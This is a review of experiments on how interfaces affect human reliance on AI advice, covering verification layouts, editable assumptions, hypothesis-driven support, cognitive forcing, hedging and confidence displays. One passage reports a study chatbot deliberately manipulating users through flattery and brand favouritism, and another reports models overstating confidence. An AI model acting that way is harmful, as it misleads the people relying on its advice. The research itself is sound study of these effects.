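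An experiment with 125 university students shows how much layout can reduce the effort of checking a solution. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave each student ten worked solutions to school maths problems and asked whether each was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. One problem was to find the area in square feet of a bathroom that is ten 6-inch tiles wide and twenty long. The answer is 50, and if a solution didn't convert the tile size to feet, anyone would be able to find the error from the question alone.

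One group read the solution as ordinary text. The others could move through it step by step, with each quantity in its own colour and a summary of the problem alongside. They saw the steps as highlighted text, simplified computer code or a diagram.

| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Found the wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
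| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

All three interactive formats beat ordinary text on both measures, and the differences among the three in judging solutions weren't statistically significant. The researchers had planted an error in nine of the ten solutions, so a student who marked everything "incorrect" without reading would have scored 90% on judging solutions (the first column), more than any group averaged. An interface could therefore have raised that score just by making students more suspicious. Suspicion alone is much less help in finding the wrong step, and there the diagram's advantage was larger, at 19 percentage points.

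Students took an average of 58 seconds per problem with the diagram and 65 with ordinary text, but none of the differences in time between formats were statistically significant. The formats also combined several features, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the colours, the summary and the controls.

Zhou and colleagues cite Fok and Weld's (2024) argument that explanations are useful only when they let people verify the AI's answer, rather than just accept plausible reasoning. The maths problems meet this condition unusually well, because everything the student needs to check the answer is on the screen. The explanations in the hiring experiment do not meet it, because a reader can confirm every statement in an explanation and still accept bad advice if the fault is something the explanation leaves out. The argument about the better-educated candidate was true and easy to check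 against the past decisions, but checking it could not reveal that the AI had overlooked the most important score.

For this reason, an interface should show the AI's assumptions and the gaps in its information, along with the reasons for its advice. It should list first the items the user is best placed to check, even if most of the AI's reasoning was about something else.

### Letting people edit the assumptions

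Users need a way to correct an AI's wrong assumptions. Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, first watched 15 people analyse data with a chatbot. Of the 301 messages they wrote, 36 corrected something the AI had assumed. The researchers then built two systems that list the AI's assumptions and let the user change them. One shows the assumptions for the whole task, then a plan, then the code. The other goes step by step, showing a few assumptions and the matching code each time.

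The researchers compared both systems with an ordinary chat interface, which also listed its assumptions but didn't let users edit them. Eighteen people who regularly wrote data-analysis programs did two tasks on each of the three. The researchers chose tasks that the AI always got wrong without help. For example, when asked for the top-rated Nivea products, it missed some of the company's sub-brands and misread the ratings column.

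Participants felt more in control with the editable systems and said they could check the work and fix mistakes more easily. One said that when the assumptions could not be edited, they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical". But measured performance did not differ significantly between the systems. Almost everyone finished almost every task with every system, but the researcher pointed out any remaining errors, so completion rates are weak evidence of how the systems compare.

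In 31 of the 108 attempts, participants said they had finished when an error remained, although they knew that finding the AI's mistakes was their job. The researcher had to give 13 hints with the chat interface, 10 with the system that showed everything at once and 8 with the step-by-step one. People needed fewer hints with the two editable systems, but the difference could easily be chance in a group of 18. Those systems also let people ask side questions about the data and the code, so even a clear improvement wouldn't have shown that editing caused it.

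People can feel more in control without catching more errors, and this matters for authorship. A person may reasonably value control for its own sake. But if their sense of control grows faster than their ability to find mistakes, they may sign off on work with more confidence than it deserves. Kazemitabaar and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perceived control and leave measuring actual control to future work.

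Participants also lost their later edits when they changed an early assumption, because the software regenerated everything below it. Some avoided correcting early mistakes for this reason. Doyle's truth maintenance system was designed to solve this problem. One participant wanted the system to highlight only the parts that the change had invalidated, which a record of dependencies makes possible.

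Many participants also wanted to see a result before editing anything. This makes sense, because it's hard to know which of a dozen assumptions to check until one of them produces a strange answer. People felt significantly more overwhelmed using the system that displayed everything at once than using the chat. The researchers suggest that a tool should first attempt the whole task and then give the user many places to step in.

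In *Editable XAI* (XAI stands for "explainable AI"), Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that lets people edit the rules an AI uses to make decisions. They showed 43 people from a university the rules as a tree of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a house is above a certain size. One group could only read the rules, another could edit them by hand, and a third could edit them and also ask the AI to suggest better cut-off values or a better arrangement, while limiting how far the AI could depart from their version. The tasks were predicting people's income, house prices and heart disease.

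To make participants and the AI disagree, the researchers split each dataset into two parts with different patterns, trained the AI on one part, and gave participants a guideline drawn from the other. They then asked participants to predict what the AI would decide in 20 cases.

| | Read only | Edit by hand | Edit with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted the AI's decision: income | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
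| Predicted the AI's decision: house prices | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Predicted the AI's decision: heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| AI's accuracy on data like its training data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| AI's accuracy on data like the participants' guideline | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |

The first three rows, which give results with the rules in view, show some gain in understanding, but less than it appears, because people who edited the rules were predicting an AI that they had partly written. One said, "I know the rule well because I created it." The result shows that editing makes an AI more predictable to the person who edited it, but not that editing helps people understand an AI that someone else controls.

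The last two rows show that editing by hand cut the AI's accuracy on its original kind of data by 19 percentage points and raised its accuracy on the other kind by 22. However, the overall difference between the three groups on the other kind wasn't statistically significant. So whether the edits improved the AI depends on which kind of data is more like the cases it will be used on. The researchers supplied the guideline, so they knew when the participants' beliefs were right. Outside the experiment, a user with a mistaken belief can edit the AI until it makes the same mistake.

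In an earlier study by the same researchers, 14 participants wrote their own rules while seeing an accuracy score. Most preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones. One said, "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic." This is a fairly pure form of authorship, and it can conflict with getting the right answer.

AI help eased the conflict, cutting the average editing time from about seven minutes to just over three and recovering about half of the lost accuracy. Participants welcomed suggested cut-offs on subjects they knew little about, such as a healthy maximum heart rate, but objected when the AI dropped features they cared about, such as the number of bathrooms in a house.

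An assistant should let people freely edit the assumptions they know best. If the homeowner changes the length of stay from ten years to two, the assistant should accept the change and redo the advice, since nobody else has better information. If the owner changes the interest rate forecast, the assistant should still follow the instruction, but also show what it would advise using its own forecast, so the owner can see how much the edit changed the answer.

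### What these tasks can't show about expert work

Most of these participants were not experts in what they were deciding. This problem is common even in better-designed experiments. Raees and Papangelis's review covers only studies that measured reliance on right and wrong advice, yet 20 of its 22 experiments used lay people, and nearly half used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. The review found mixed results for attempts to improve reliance, and several common kinds of explanation had no clear effect.

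Chen, Gao and Liang think experts might resist persuasive reasons better because they know more, or might be more vulnerable to an AI that writes in their professional language. More than half of their participants had some hiring experience, but the task gave them little chance to use it. The experiment also gave participants the information the AI lacked, as a score from 1 to 5, and trained them to use it. A real manager has to notice that an impression from an interview matters, realise that the AI doesn't have this information, and decide how much weight to give it. Seeing the AI's reasoning could interfere with any of these steps, but the experiment tested only the last.

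The screening study comes closest to expert work. Its participants included 72 experts and 156 non-expert community screeners, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that the AI's rationales influenced subjective judgements at every level of expertise, so expertise alone may not protect people from being swayed. But the researchers judged mistakes by the opinion of an expert panel, and experts can reasonably disagree about which inventions deserve support. A screener who disagrees with the panel hasn't necessarily made an error, whereas someone who misprices a car has.

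The experiments also made errors far more common than they would be in a product people kept using. The AI was wrong half the time about cars and general knowledge, and nine of the ten maths solutions contained a mistake. Researchers do this to get enough errors to count. A radiologist or an accountant may see dozens of sound recommendations before a bad one, and an interface that helps people find errors they expect may help much less once they have stopped looking.

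Experts also have to answer for their decisions. A participant who followed bad advice lost a few cents at most, whereas a doctor may have to justify the same choice to a patient or a court. That could make the doctor check the advice more carefully. But it could also make the doctor more inclined to rely on written reasons, because they provide a ready-made justification to put on file and because going against advice invites blame, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

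Finally, most of these studies lasted a single session, and participants in the hiring and car-price tasks never learned whether their answers were right. Professionals who use a system for months can learn where it fails, at least if they see the results of their decisions. A loan officer eventually sees which borrowers default, but never learns whether the applicants they refused would have defaulted too.

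## Experiments on withholding recommendations and making people think first

People often accept an AI's answer more readily when the AI explains it, whether or not the answer is right. Some designers therefore leave out the recommendation and show the evidence for and against each option. Others keep the recommendation but make people think before they see it.

### Evidence in place of an answer

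In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support*, Miller (2023) imagines two friends who both have good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. Prudence does the same for any other option you raise, but never tells you which to choose. When Miller asked the audience at a talk which friend they would prefer, only three of more than 100 people chose Bluster.

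Most AI advisers, like Bluster, provide what Miller calls recommendation-driven support. Even when such a system explains why it rejected the alternatives, the explanation still supports its one recommendation. A user who disagrees gets little help in judging their own option.

Hypothesis-driven support, which Miller also calls evaluative AI, works like Prudence. Miller sketches a screen for diagnosing skin lesions that starts with seven possible conditions and highlights the three likely ones. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the screen lists the evidence for it (for example, the lesion is on the back and sometimes bleeds) and against it (an asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour). The doctor can then look at melanoma the same way.

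Miller bases the proposal on research into how experts decide. In one study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on a single explanation did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best performers quickly chose an explanation and then looked for evidence against it. A system that gives only the case for its own answer does little to help people find evidence against it.

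Miller recommends this design for decisions that have serious consequences and come up rarely, where the person is accountable and has time to explore. Refinancing a mortgage fits these conditions well, since owners do it rarely and live with the result for years. Recommendations may still be best when someone has to make many decisions quickly. Miller also admits that people may ignore the evidence just as they ignore explanations, and that they may like the design less because it takes more effort.

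### How to weigh evidence

De Kleer's labels show which assumptions support a conclusion, but not how strongly. A quantity called the weight of evidence can fill that gap. It is the logarithm of how much likelier a finding is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

weight of evidence = log [ P(finding if the hypothesis is true) / P(finding if it is false) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero does neither. Suppose someone wants to know whether a house belongs in the most expensive third of the market. These figures are illustrative, and the logarithms are to base 2:

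| Finding | Share of expensive houses | Share of other houses | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent construction | 60% | 15% | 4 | +2 |
| Over 60 years old | 20% | 40% | ½ | −1 |
| Total | | | 2 | +1 |

Each unit of weight doubles the odds. Before anyone looks at the house, the odds that it is in the top third are 1 to 2. A total weight of +1 doubles them to 1 to 1, or a probability of 50%. An interface can show the two findings separately, so the user sees a strong point in favour and a weaker one against.

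Adding the weights is correct only if the findings are independent once the price band is known. If old houses also tend to be badly built, the total counts some of the same evidence twice. A finding can also have a large weight for a bad reason. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a skin image in which the model treats dense hair as significant. A clinician who knows that hair is irrelevant can set its weight to zero and keep the rest of the evidence.

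### A test with house prices

Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. The recommendation group also saw the AI's prediction and the weights of evidence for it. The explanation-only group saw the same weights without the prediction. The hypothesis-driven group saw the weights for all three price bands, also without a prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

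| | Recommendation | Explanation only | Hypothesis-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Time taken | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

The Brier score measures accuracy and confidence together. Participants said how likely their answer was to be right, and the score is the average squared gap between that probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so a lower score is better. The hypothesis-driven group did significantly better than the other two, but none of the groups did well. Someone who claimed to be 50% sure of every answer would have scored 0.25.

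Showing people evidence for every option instead of a recommendation cut over-reliance by about 21 percentage points but raised under-reliance by about 7. That tradeoff is worthwhile when the AI is wrong half the time. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, the recommendation would lead to fewer mistakes once the AI was right more than about three quarters of the time. The actual threshold is probably lower, because some people who avoid the AI's wrong answer will pick the other wrong one.

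The hypothesis-driven group never saw a prediction but still chose the AI's wrong answer more than half the time, because their evidence came from the same model. In a follow-up study, Le and colleagues asked 95 people to explain their choices. For one house, the right answer was "high", but the evidence all favoured "medium" and counted strongly against "high", and everyone chose "medium". Withholding a recommendation removes the temptation to agree with it but doesn't correct the model's mistakes.

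The follow-up also shows why people relied too little on the AI in the explanation-only design. They couldn't interpret evidence without knowing what it was evidence for, so they often ignored it. Those who saw all three options used the evidence more, and some noticed when two price bands were almost equally likely, which a single recommendation would have hidden.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

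Two groups can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, measures this with two numbers. Sensitivity (*d*′) is how well a person can tell real cases from false ones. The criterion (*c*) is how much evidence they require before saying yes. Both depend on the hit rate *H*, which is how often the person says yes to a real case, and the false-alarm rate *F*, which is how often they say yes to a false one:

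- *d*′ = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)
- *c* = −½ × [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% becomes about −1. The criterion measures how reluctant someone is to say yes, and it is negative for people who say yes readily.

Suppose two teams of investigators each examine 100 files that really do match a suspect and 100 that don't:

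| | Cautious team | Eager team |
|---|---|---|
| Real matches found | 60 | 90 |
| Real matches missed | 40 | 10 |
| False matches | 10 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Sensitivity (*d*′) | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Criterion (*c*) | +0.51 | −0.51 |

A study that reported only accuracy would find no difference between the teams, although the eager one makes four times as many false accusations.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment in which 290 people saw sets of 16 words and judged whether some of the words shared a particular theme. The puzzles included misleading words, and the AI's advice was right 70% of the time. One group had no AI. Three groups got a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group, called hypothesis-driven, got evidence to explore but no recommendation.

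Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. It was 1.16 for people without AI, and lower by 0.19 with a recommendation alone, 0.34 with an explanation added and 0.21 with the exploration tools added. In the hypothesis-driven group it was 0.09 lower, which was not a statistically significant difference. People who got recommendations were therefore more inclined to say that a theme was present, most of all when they also got an explanation.

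This hidden bias, as Benk and Miller call it, isn't always harmful. People without AI were very reluctant to say yes, so the recommendations moved people closer to neutral. A lower threshold for saying yes is dangerous when a false alarm is worse than a miss, as with criminal accusations, and useful when a miss is worse, as with cancer screening. The designs also differed less than the paper's argument suggests. The hypothesis-driven group's threshold was about halfway between those of the group given a plain recommendation and the group without AI.

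The hypothesis-driven group benefited but was slower in this experiment, taking 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for the group given a plain recommendation. Le and colleagues had found no difference in time. Benk and Miller also report that people who knew more about the task had better sensitivity but did not differ in criterion, and conclude that experts are just as susceptible. However, their participants were lay people solving word puzzles, so the result is weak evidence about professionals.

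*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) reports an online experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same AI only flagged something about the case, without recommending an action, their decisions stayed unbiased. McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which people are reluctant to go against a recommendation, would predict this difference.

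### Making people think before they see the advice

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes the user think before accepting advice. It has roots in medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty judgements. Le and colleagues list four versions that researchers have tried with AI:

- **Answer first:** the person decides, then sees the recommendation and may change their mind.
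- **Wait:** the recommendation appears after 30 seconds.
- **On demand:** the recommendation appears only if the person asks for it.
- **Explanation only:** the person sees the AI's reasons but not its answer.

Miller objects that these designs only make Bluster pause before speaking, because the evidence still concerns just the AI's preferred option.

Much of the later work builds on *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which compared forcing steps with ordinary explanations. According to Miller, forcing slightly reduced over-reliance but made no significant difference to overall performance, and participants liked these designs least. The study also found that forcing helped people more if they had a high need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. This weakens the case for imposing the step on everyone for their own good, because all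 users have to make some extra effort and those least inclined to think a decision through unprompted benefit least.

Forcing can also fail completely. Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026, *Scientific Reports*) tested it with 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026, *AI Watchdog*) reported that three different forcing steps failed to reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

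In the 2022 experiment, by contrast, the bias disappeared when the AI stopped recommending an action. The two studies used different participants and materials, so the comparison is loose. A plausible explanation is that thinking more doesn't reveal that an AI is biased, whereas without a recommendation people rely on their own judgement, which was unbiased in the 2022 experiment.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues found no clear benefit from making people think first in their own experiment either. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. Participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without any protection, 53.7% when warnings appeared at the moment of manipulation, and 63.0% when they also had to write a response to each warning. The last figure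 did not differ significantly from either of the others. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment can't show that the written response made the warnings less effective, but it gives designers no reason to require one.

Another approach is to show only part of an explanation, so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this on 264 people finding the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that complete explanations reduced it more. People can easily check a complete path or spelling, and hiding part of it makes checking harder.

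### Questioning an AI's plan

Many AI tools now show users a plan of the steps they will take, so that users can catch a misunderstanding. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether forcing steps make people examine such plans more critically. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews, each with an AI-generated plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Participants rated the work, did one of the following, and then rated it again and gave written feedback:

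- **No step:** they clicked "Proceed".
- **Assumptions:** they chose a step in the plan and identified what the AI had assumed, from a list or in their own words.
- **What if:** they picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both:** they did the assumptions exercise and then the what-if exercise.

The assumptions exercise asks people to identify what the advice depends on instead of telling them. For example, the mortgage assistant would ask the homeowner to find the assumption behind its advice, which is that the owner will stay in the home for a long time.

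People who did the assumptions exercise accepted faulty work least often, and people who did the what-if exercise accepted it most often, a statistically significant difference. But neither group differed significantly from people who just clicked "Proceed", so the experiment doesn't show that either exercise is better than no exercise.

The results for accuracy contradict each other. In the simple comparison, the assumptions group gave correct feedback most often. In a regression that adjusted for the task and for participants' traits, the same group did worst, with odds of being correct less than half those of the no-step group (an odds ratio of 0.45). People also did better on the faulty plans in the regression, but worse in the simple comparison. Differences between people can't easily explain that difference, since everyone did all five tasks. One of the analyses may have right and wrong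 answers coded the wrong way round. Until someone resolves this, the study is weak support for making people look for assumptions.

Participants didn't mind the exercises much, and reported workload was similar in all four groups. Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who had tried the assumptions exercise, the what-if exercise and no step. Six liked the assumptions exercise best, four preferred the what-if exercise, and one preferred no step. People complained mostly when the AI's reasoning already seemed clear, and one person then found the assumptions prompt "more annoying than helpful". In the main experiment, people rated the combination of both exercises as the most helpful, although it didn't significantly improve their feedback. People more familiar with AI tools were less likely to revise their first rating, so regular users may be the hardest to influence.

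### Making a chatbot less convenient

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six ways of slowing people down as they write with a chatbot. Each of the 24 participants wrote eight short paragraphs: one with each design, one with an ordinary chatbot and one alone. They then rated how strongly they felt the writing was their own.

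| Design | What the user has to do | Sense of ownership (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | Nothing extra | 2.0 |
| Hold Reveal | Hold down four keys to see the reply | 3.0 |
| User Echo | Draft an answer before the AI replies | 3.0 |
| Timer Lockout | Unlock the reply for 15 seconds at a time | 3.2 |
| Less is More | Work with replies of one sentence | 3.4 |
| Think Multiplier | Write at least 20 words and get about half as many back | 3.9 |
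| Elenchus | Respond to questions, since the AI gives no answers | 4.3 |
| Writing alone | Do without AI | 4.7 |

All six designs increased people's sense of ownership, but they also increased workload, frustration and the time taken. On average, each took longer than writing alone. People who wrote alone also remembered their text best, scoring 0.88 out of 1 on a later recall test, compared with 0.38 for people who used the ordinary chatbot. Someone who only wants a paragraph to feel like their own would therefore do better to write it alone. The designs need some other advantage to justify their drawbacks, such as better writing, which the experiment didn't measure.

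Elenchus is close to the Socratic tutor Koralus recommends, and it had the best results of the six designs on ownership and recall. One participant found its questions "pretty helpful" for deciding what to think about. Another already knew what to argue and wanted "information or things to back up my thoughts", but got more questions. User Echo, a version of answering first, added the least frustration but was the only design that did not improve recall.

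One participant got around Think Multiplier's 20-word minimum by typing strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the AI's earlier replies. One complained about having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words." The same rule led another participant to think harder and give better answers, so whether the effort is worthwhile depends on the user's goal.

### Adapting the help to the person

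If forcing suits some people and decisions better than others, a system could vary how much help it gives. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, built such a system at Harvard and tested it on 316 people, then on 964. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as a man who wants to become more flexible and lose weight. For each choice, the system either gave no help, showed only an explanation, showed a recommendation with an explanation, or let the participant ask for advice.

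The team had first collected decisions from 142 people who got these kinds of help more or less at random. The software used that data to estimate which kind worked best in each of 64 situations. A situation combined the person's need for cognition, their initial skill, their record on similar questions, the topic of the question and whether the AI was right. The software chose the help that maximised a score:

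score = (1 − λ) × accuracy now + λ × accuracy later without AI

The system optimizes only for getting the present decision right when λ is 0, and only for what the person learns when λ is 1.

In both experiments, people whose system aimed for accuracy did significantly better than people with any other kind of support, including those who always got a recommendation and an explanation. According to *AI Recommendations*, an AlphaGalileo press release about the study, people working with the system in many cases outperformed both people alone and the AI alone.

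But unlike any real product, the system had data on whether the AI's recommendation was right, so it could learn to hold back bad advice. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, calls this simplification unrealistic. The AI was wrong on 28.6% of the test questions, so avoiding its mistakes helped a lot. A working system would have to estimate when the AI was likely to be wrong, and its gains would depend on how good those estimates were.

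Teaching people proved harder. The version that aimed for learning beat the version that aimed for accuracy only among people with a low need for cognition, and only in the smaller experiment. Buçinca and colleagues think the main problem is that few techniques reliably help people learn. They knew of only one, showing an explanation without a recommendation, and a single study supported it.

In the experiments, people with a low need for cognition seldom asked for the AI's advice when they had to request it, while people with a high need for cognition were more than twice as eager to see it. A "show advice" button leaves the choice to the user, but many of those who would benefit may never press it. An adaptive system can show them the advice without being asked, but it uses a personality score to decide what each person sees. That score may not match what a person needs at the time, such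 as when someone with a low score has a good reason to want the full recommendation or someone with a high score is in a hurry. The system could start with the kind of help that seems most suitable and let users switch to another at any time.

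## Experiments on how confident and authoritative the AI appears

The two kinds of authority signal, how far to believe an AI and what it is entitled to decide, don't always go together. A football referee's decision stands even when the replay proves it wrong, while a weather forecaster who is right nine days out of ten still has no say in whether you hold the picnic. The mortgage assistant could write "There's a 90% chance this saves you money, but it's your decision", which expresses high confidence but leaves the choice to the user. It could also write "I've picked a loan for you, though this is a rough guess", making the choice itself despite its low confidence.

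### Why a fluent answer sounds certain

People who don't know something tend to hesitate or leave out the details, so listeners treat a smooth, detailed answer as a sign of knowledge. A language model writes just as smoothly when it is wrong, so its answers sound confident even if nobody designed them to. Users also take the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence. One participant in an experiment on hedging wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

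*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research in which models favoured decisive answers and seldom hedged. In a 2023 study it covers, models asked to state their confidence gave an average of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. Newer models may do better. Another study found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious, which is when a false impression of certainty could do the most harm.

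### What calibration means

A confidence signal is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. For example, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be right.

Suppose a wrong answer costs the user $100, and checking an answer takes $15 worth of time and catches every mistake. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 15%, so a sensible user accepts answers with more than 85% confidence and checks the rest. These figures are illustrative:

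| Stated confidence | Share actually right | What the user does | Average cost per answer | Cost of the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | Accepts | $10 | $10 |
| 90% | 70% | Accepts | $30 | $15 |
| 80% | 95% | Checks | $15 | $5 |

In the second row, the user responds correctly to the signal but still loses twice as much as they would have by checking. In the third row, the AI understates its confidence, which wastes the user's time.

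A confidence signal can be calibrated without being useful. Suppose checking an answer costs $15 and accepting a wrong one costs $100. An AI that is right 80% of the time and attaches "80%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the user has to check all of them, which costs $1,500 per 100 answers. Another AI also gets 80 out of 100 right, but gives 95% confidence to 80 answers (76 of them right) and 20% to the other 20 (four right). The user then accepts the first group, losing $400 to four mistakes, and checks the second for $300. The total is only $700 because the confidence levels show which answers to check.

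### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on hedging, run in 2023. In it, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any sources they liked. Most also saw an AI search engine's answers, half of which were wrong. In two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The rest of each answer was the same with or without the hedge.

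| | No AI | AI without hedges | Impersonal hedges | First-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | n/a | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy, compared with no hedging. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that weren't statistically significant. The two kinds of hedge didn't differ significantly on either measure, so the experiment doesn't show that "I'm not sure" improves decisions more than "It's not clear" does. The two kinds did differ in how willing people were to use the system.

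The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge carried no information about whether the answer was wrong. It could still help because the AI was wrong half the time and people did better without it. An exploratory analysis shows what a hedge did to people's accuracy:

| | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |
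| First-person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |

If people responded the same way to an AI that was right nine times out of ten, impersonal hedges added at random would lower their accuracy by about nine percentage points, and first-person hedges by about two. A product with an accurate model therefore needs hedges that appear mainly when the model is likely to be wrong.

The two wordings also seem to affect people differently. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. Seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers may have made them warier of all the others. The impersonal group showed no such effect. This fits how people explained the hedges afterwards. Those who saw first-person hedges were more likely to blame the AI's limitations (20.7% against 7.4%), while those who saw impersonal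 ones more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. If the hedges are well calibrated, the impersonal wording might be better, since people would doubt only the hedged answer, not the whole system.

A few participants thought the AI hedged to seem human or avoid liability, which gave them no reason to check the answer. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which reliance on a program called ShapeBot depended on whether it said it "thinks" or "knows" something, and on whether it referred to itself as "I" or by name.

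Based on this research, Microsoft's design guidance page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* now recommends first-person hedges such as "I am 60% confident that…". It warns designers to test such wording with their own users because it can backfire.

### Confidence as a number

A long answer may contain one doubtful claim among several reliable ones, which a single confidence percentage can't show. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detailed uncertainty information helps. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, four of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on individual words.

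| | No display | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more, but there was no sign that it helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. People may have agreed more because most of the text had little or no shading, which made it look safe.

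People who saw the step-by-step display opened a link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people with no display, and they also did fewer web searches. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge reliability without outside help. But its scores came from the same model that wrote the answers, so they were not an independent check, and the people who saw them were no more accurate.

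The scores were also of doubtful quality. The researchers didn't select for good ones because they wanted to reproduce current practice, in which models are often overconfident. The experiment therefore tested the signals that products can easily provide, and a well-calibrated score might do better. Each display also used its own method of estimating uncertainty, so the results can't separate the effect of the level of detail from the effect of the quality of the numbers.

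Another problem with word-level shading is that it shows how likely the model was to choose each word, not whether the claim is true. In "The fees are roughly $4,000", the model might be unsure only whether to write "roughly" or "about". The interface would then shade "roughly" and leave the figure unmarked, even if it was wrong.

### Adviser, colleague or decision-maker

An AI's role can signal what it is entitled to decide. Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026), in *Who Does What?*, reviewed 113 papers on decisions made with language models and identified 17 roles. They arrange these by how much control the AI has, as in this selection:

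| Who has more control | Role | What the AI contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | Expert persona, judge | A verdict |
| Shared | Communicator, knowledge checker, consensus generator | Explanations, facts or a summary of opinions for people to interpret |
| The person | Data processor, implicit reasoner | Prepared data, or hints that stop short of an answer |

Roles also differ in social position. A devil's advocate challenges the user, while a "user aligner" fits its output to the user's preferences. Some products let people choose a role, as DuckDuckGo's chat service does with options such as teacher, editor and brainstorming partner. Chappidi and colleagues note that companies generally offer such roles without evaluating how they affect people.

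Developers often begin their instructions to a model with a line like "You are an expert medical doctor", but the review found only limited evidence that this reliably improves the answers. If the interface also introduces the AI to patients as a medical expert, the title may raise their trust without making the answers more accurate.

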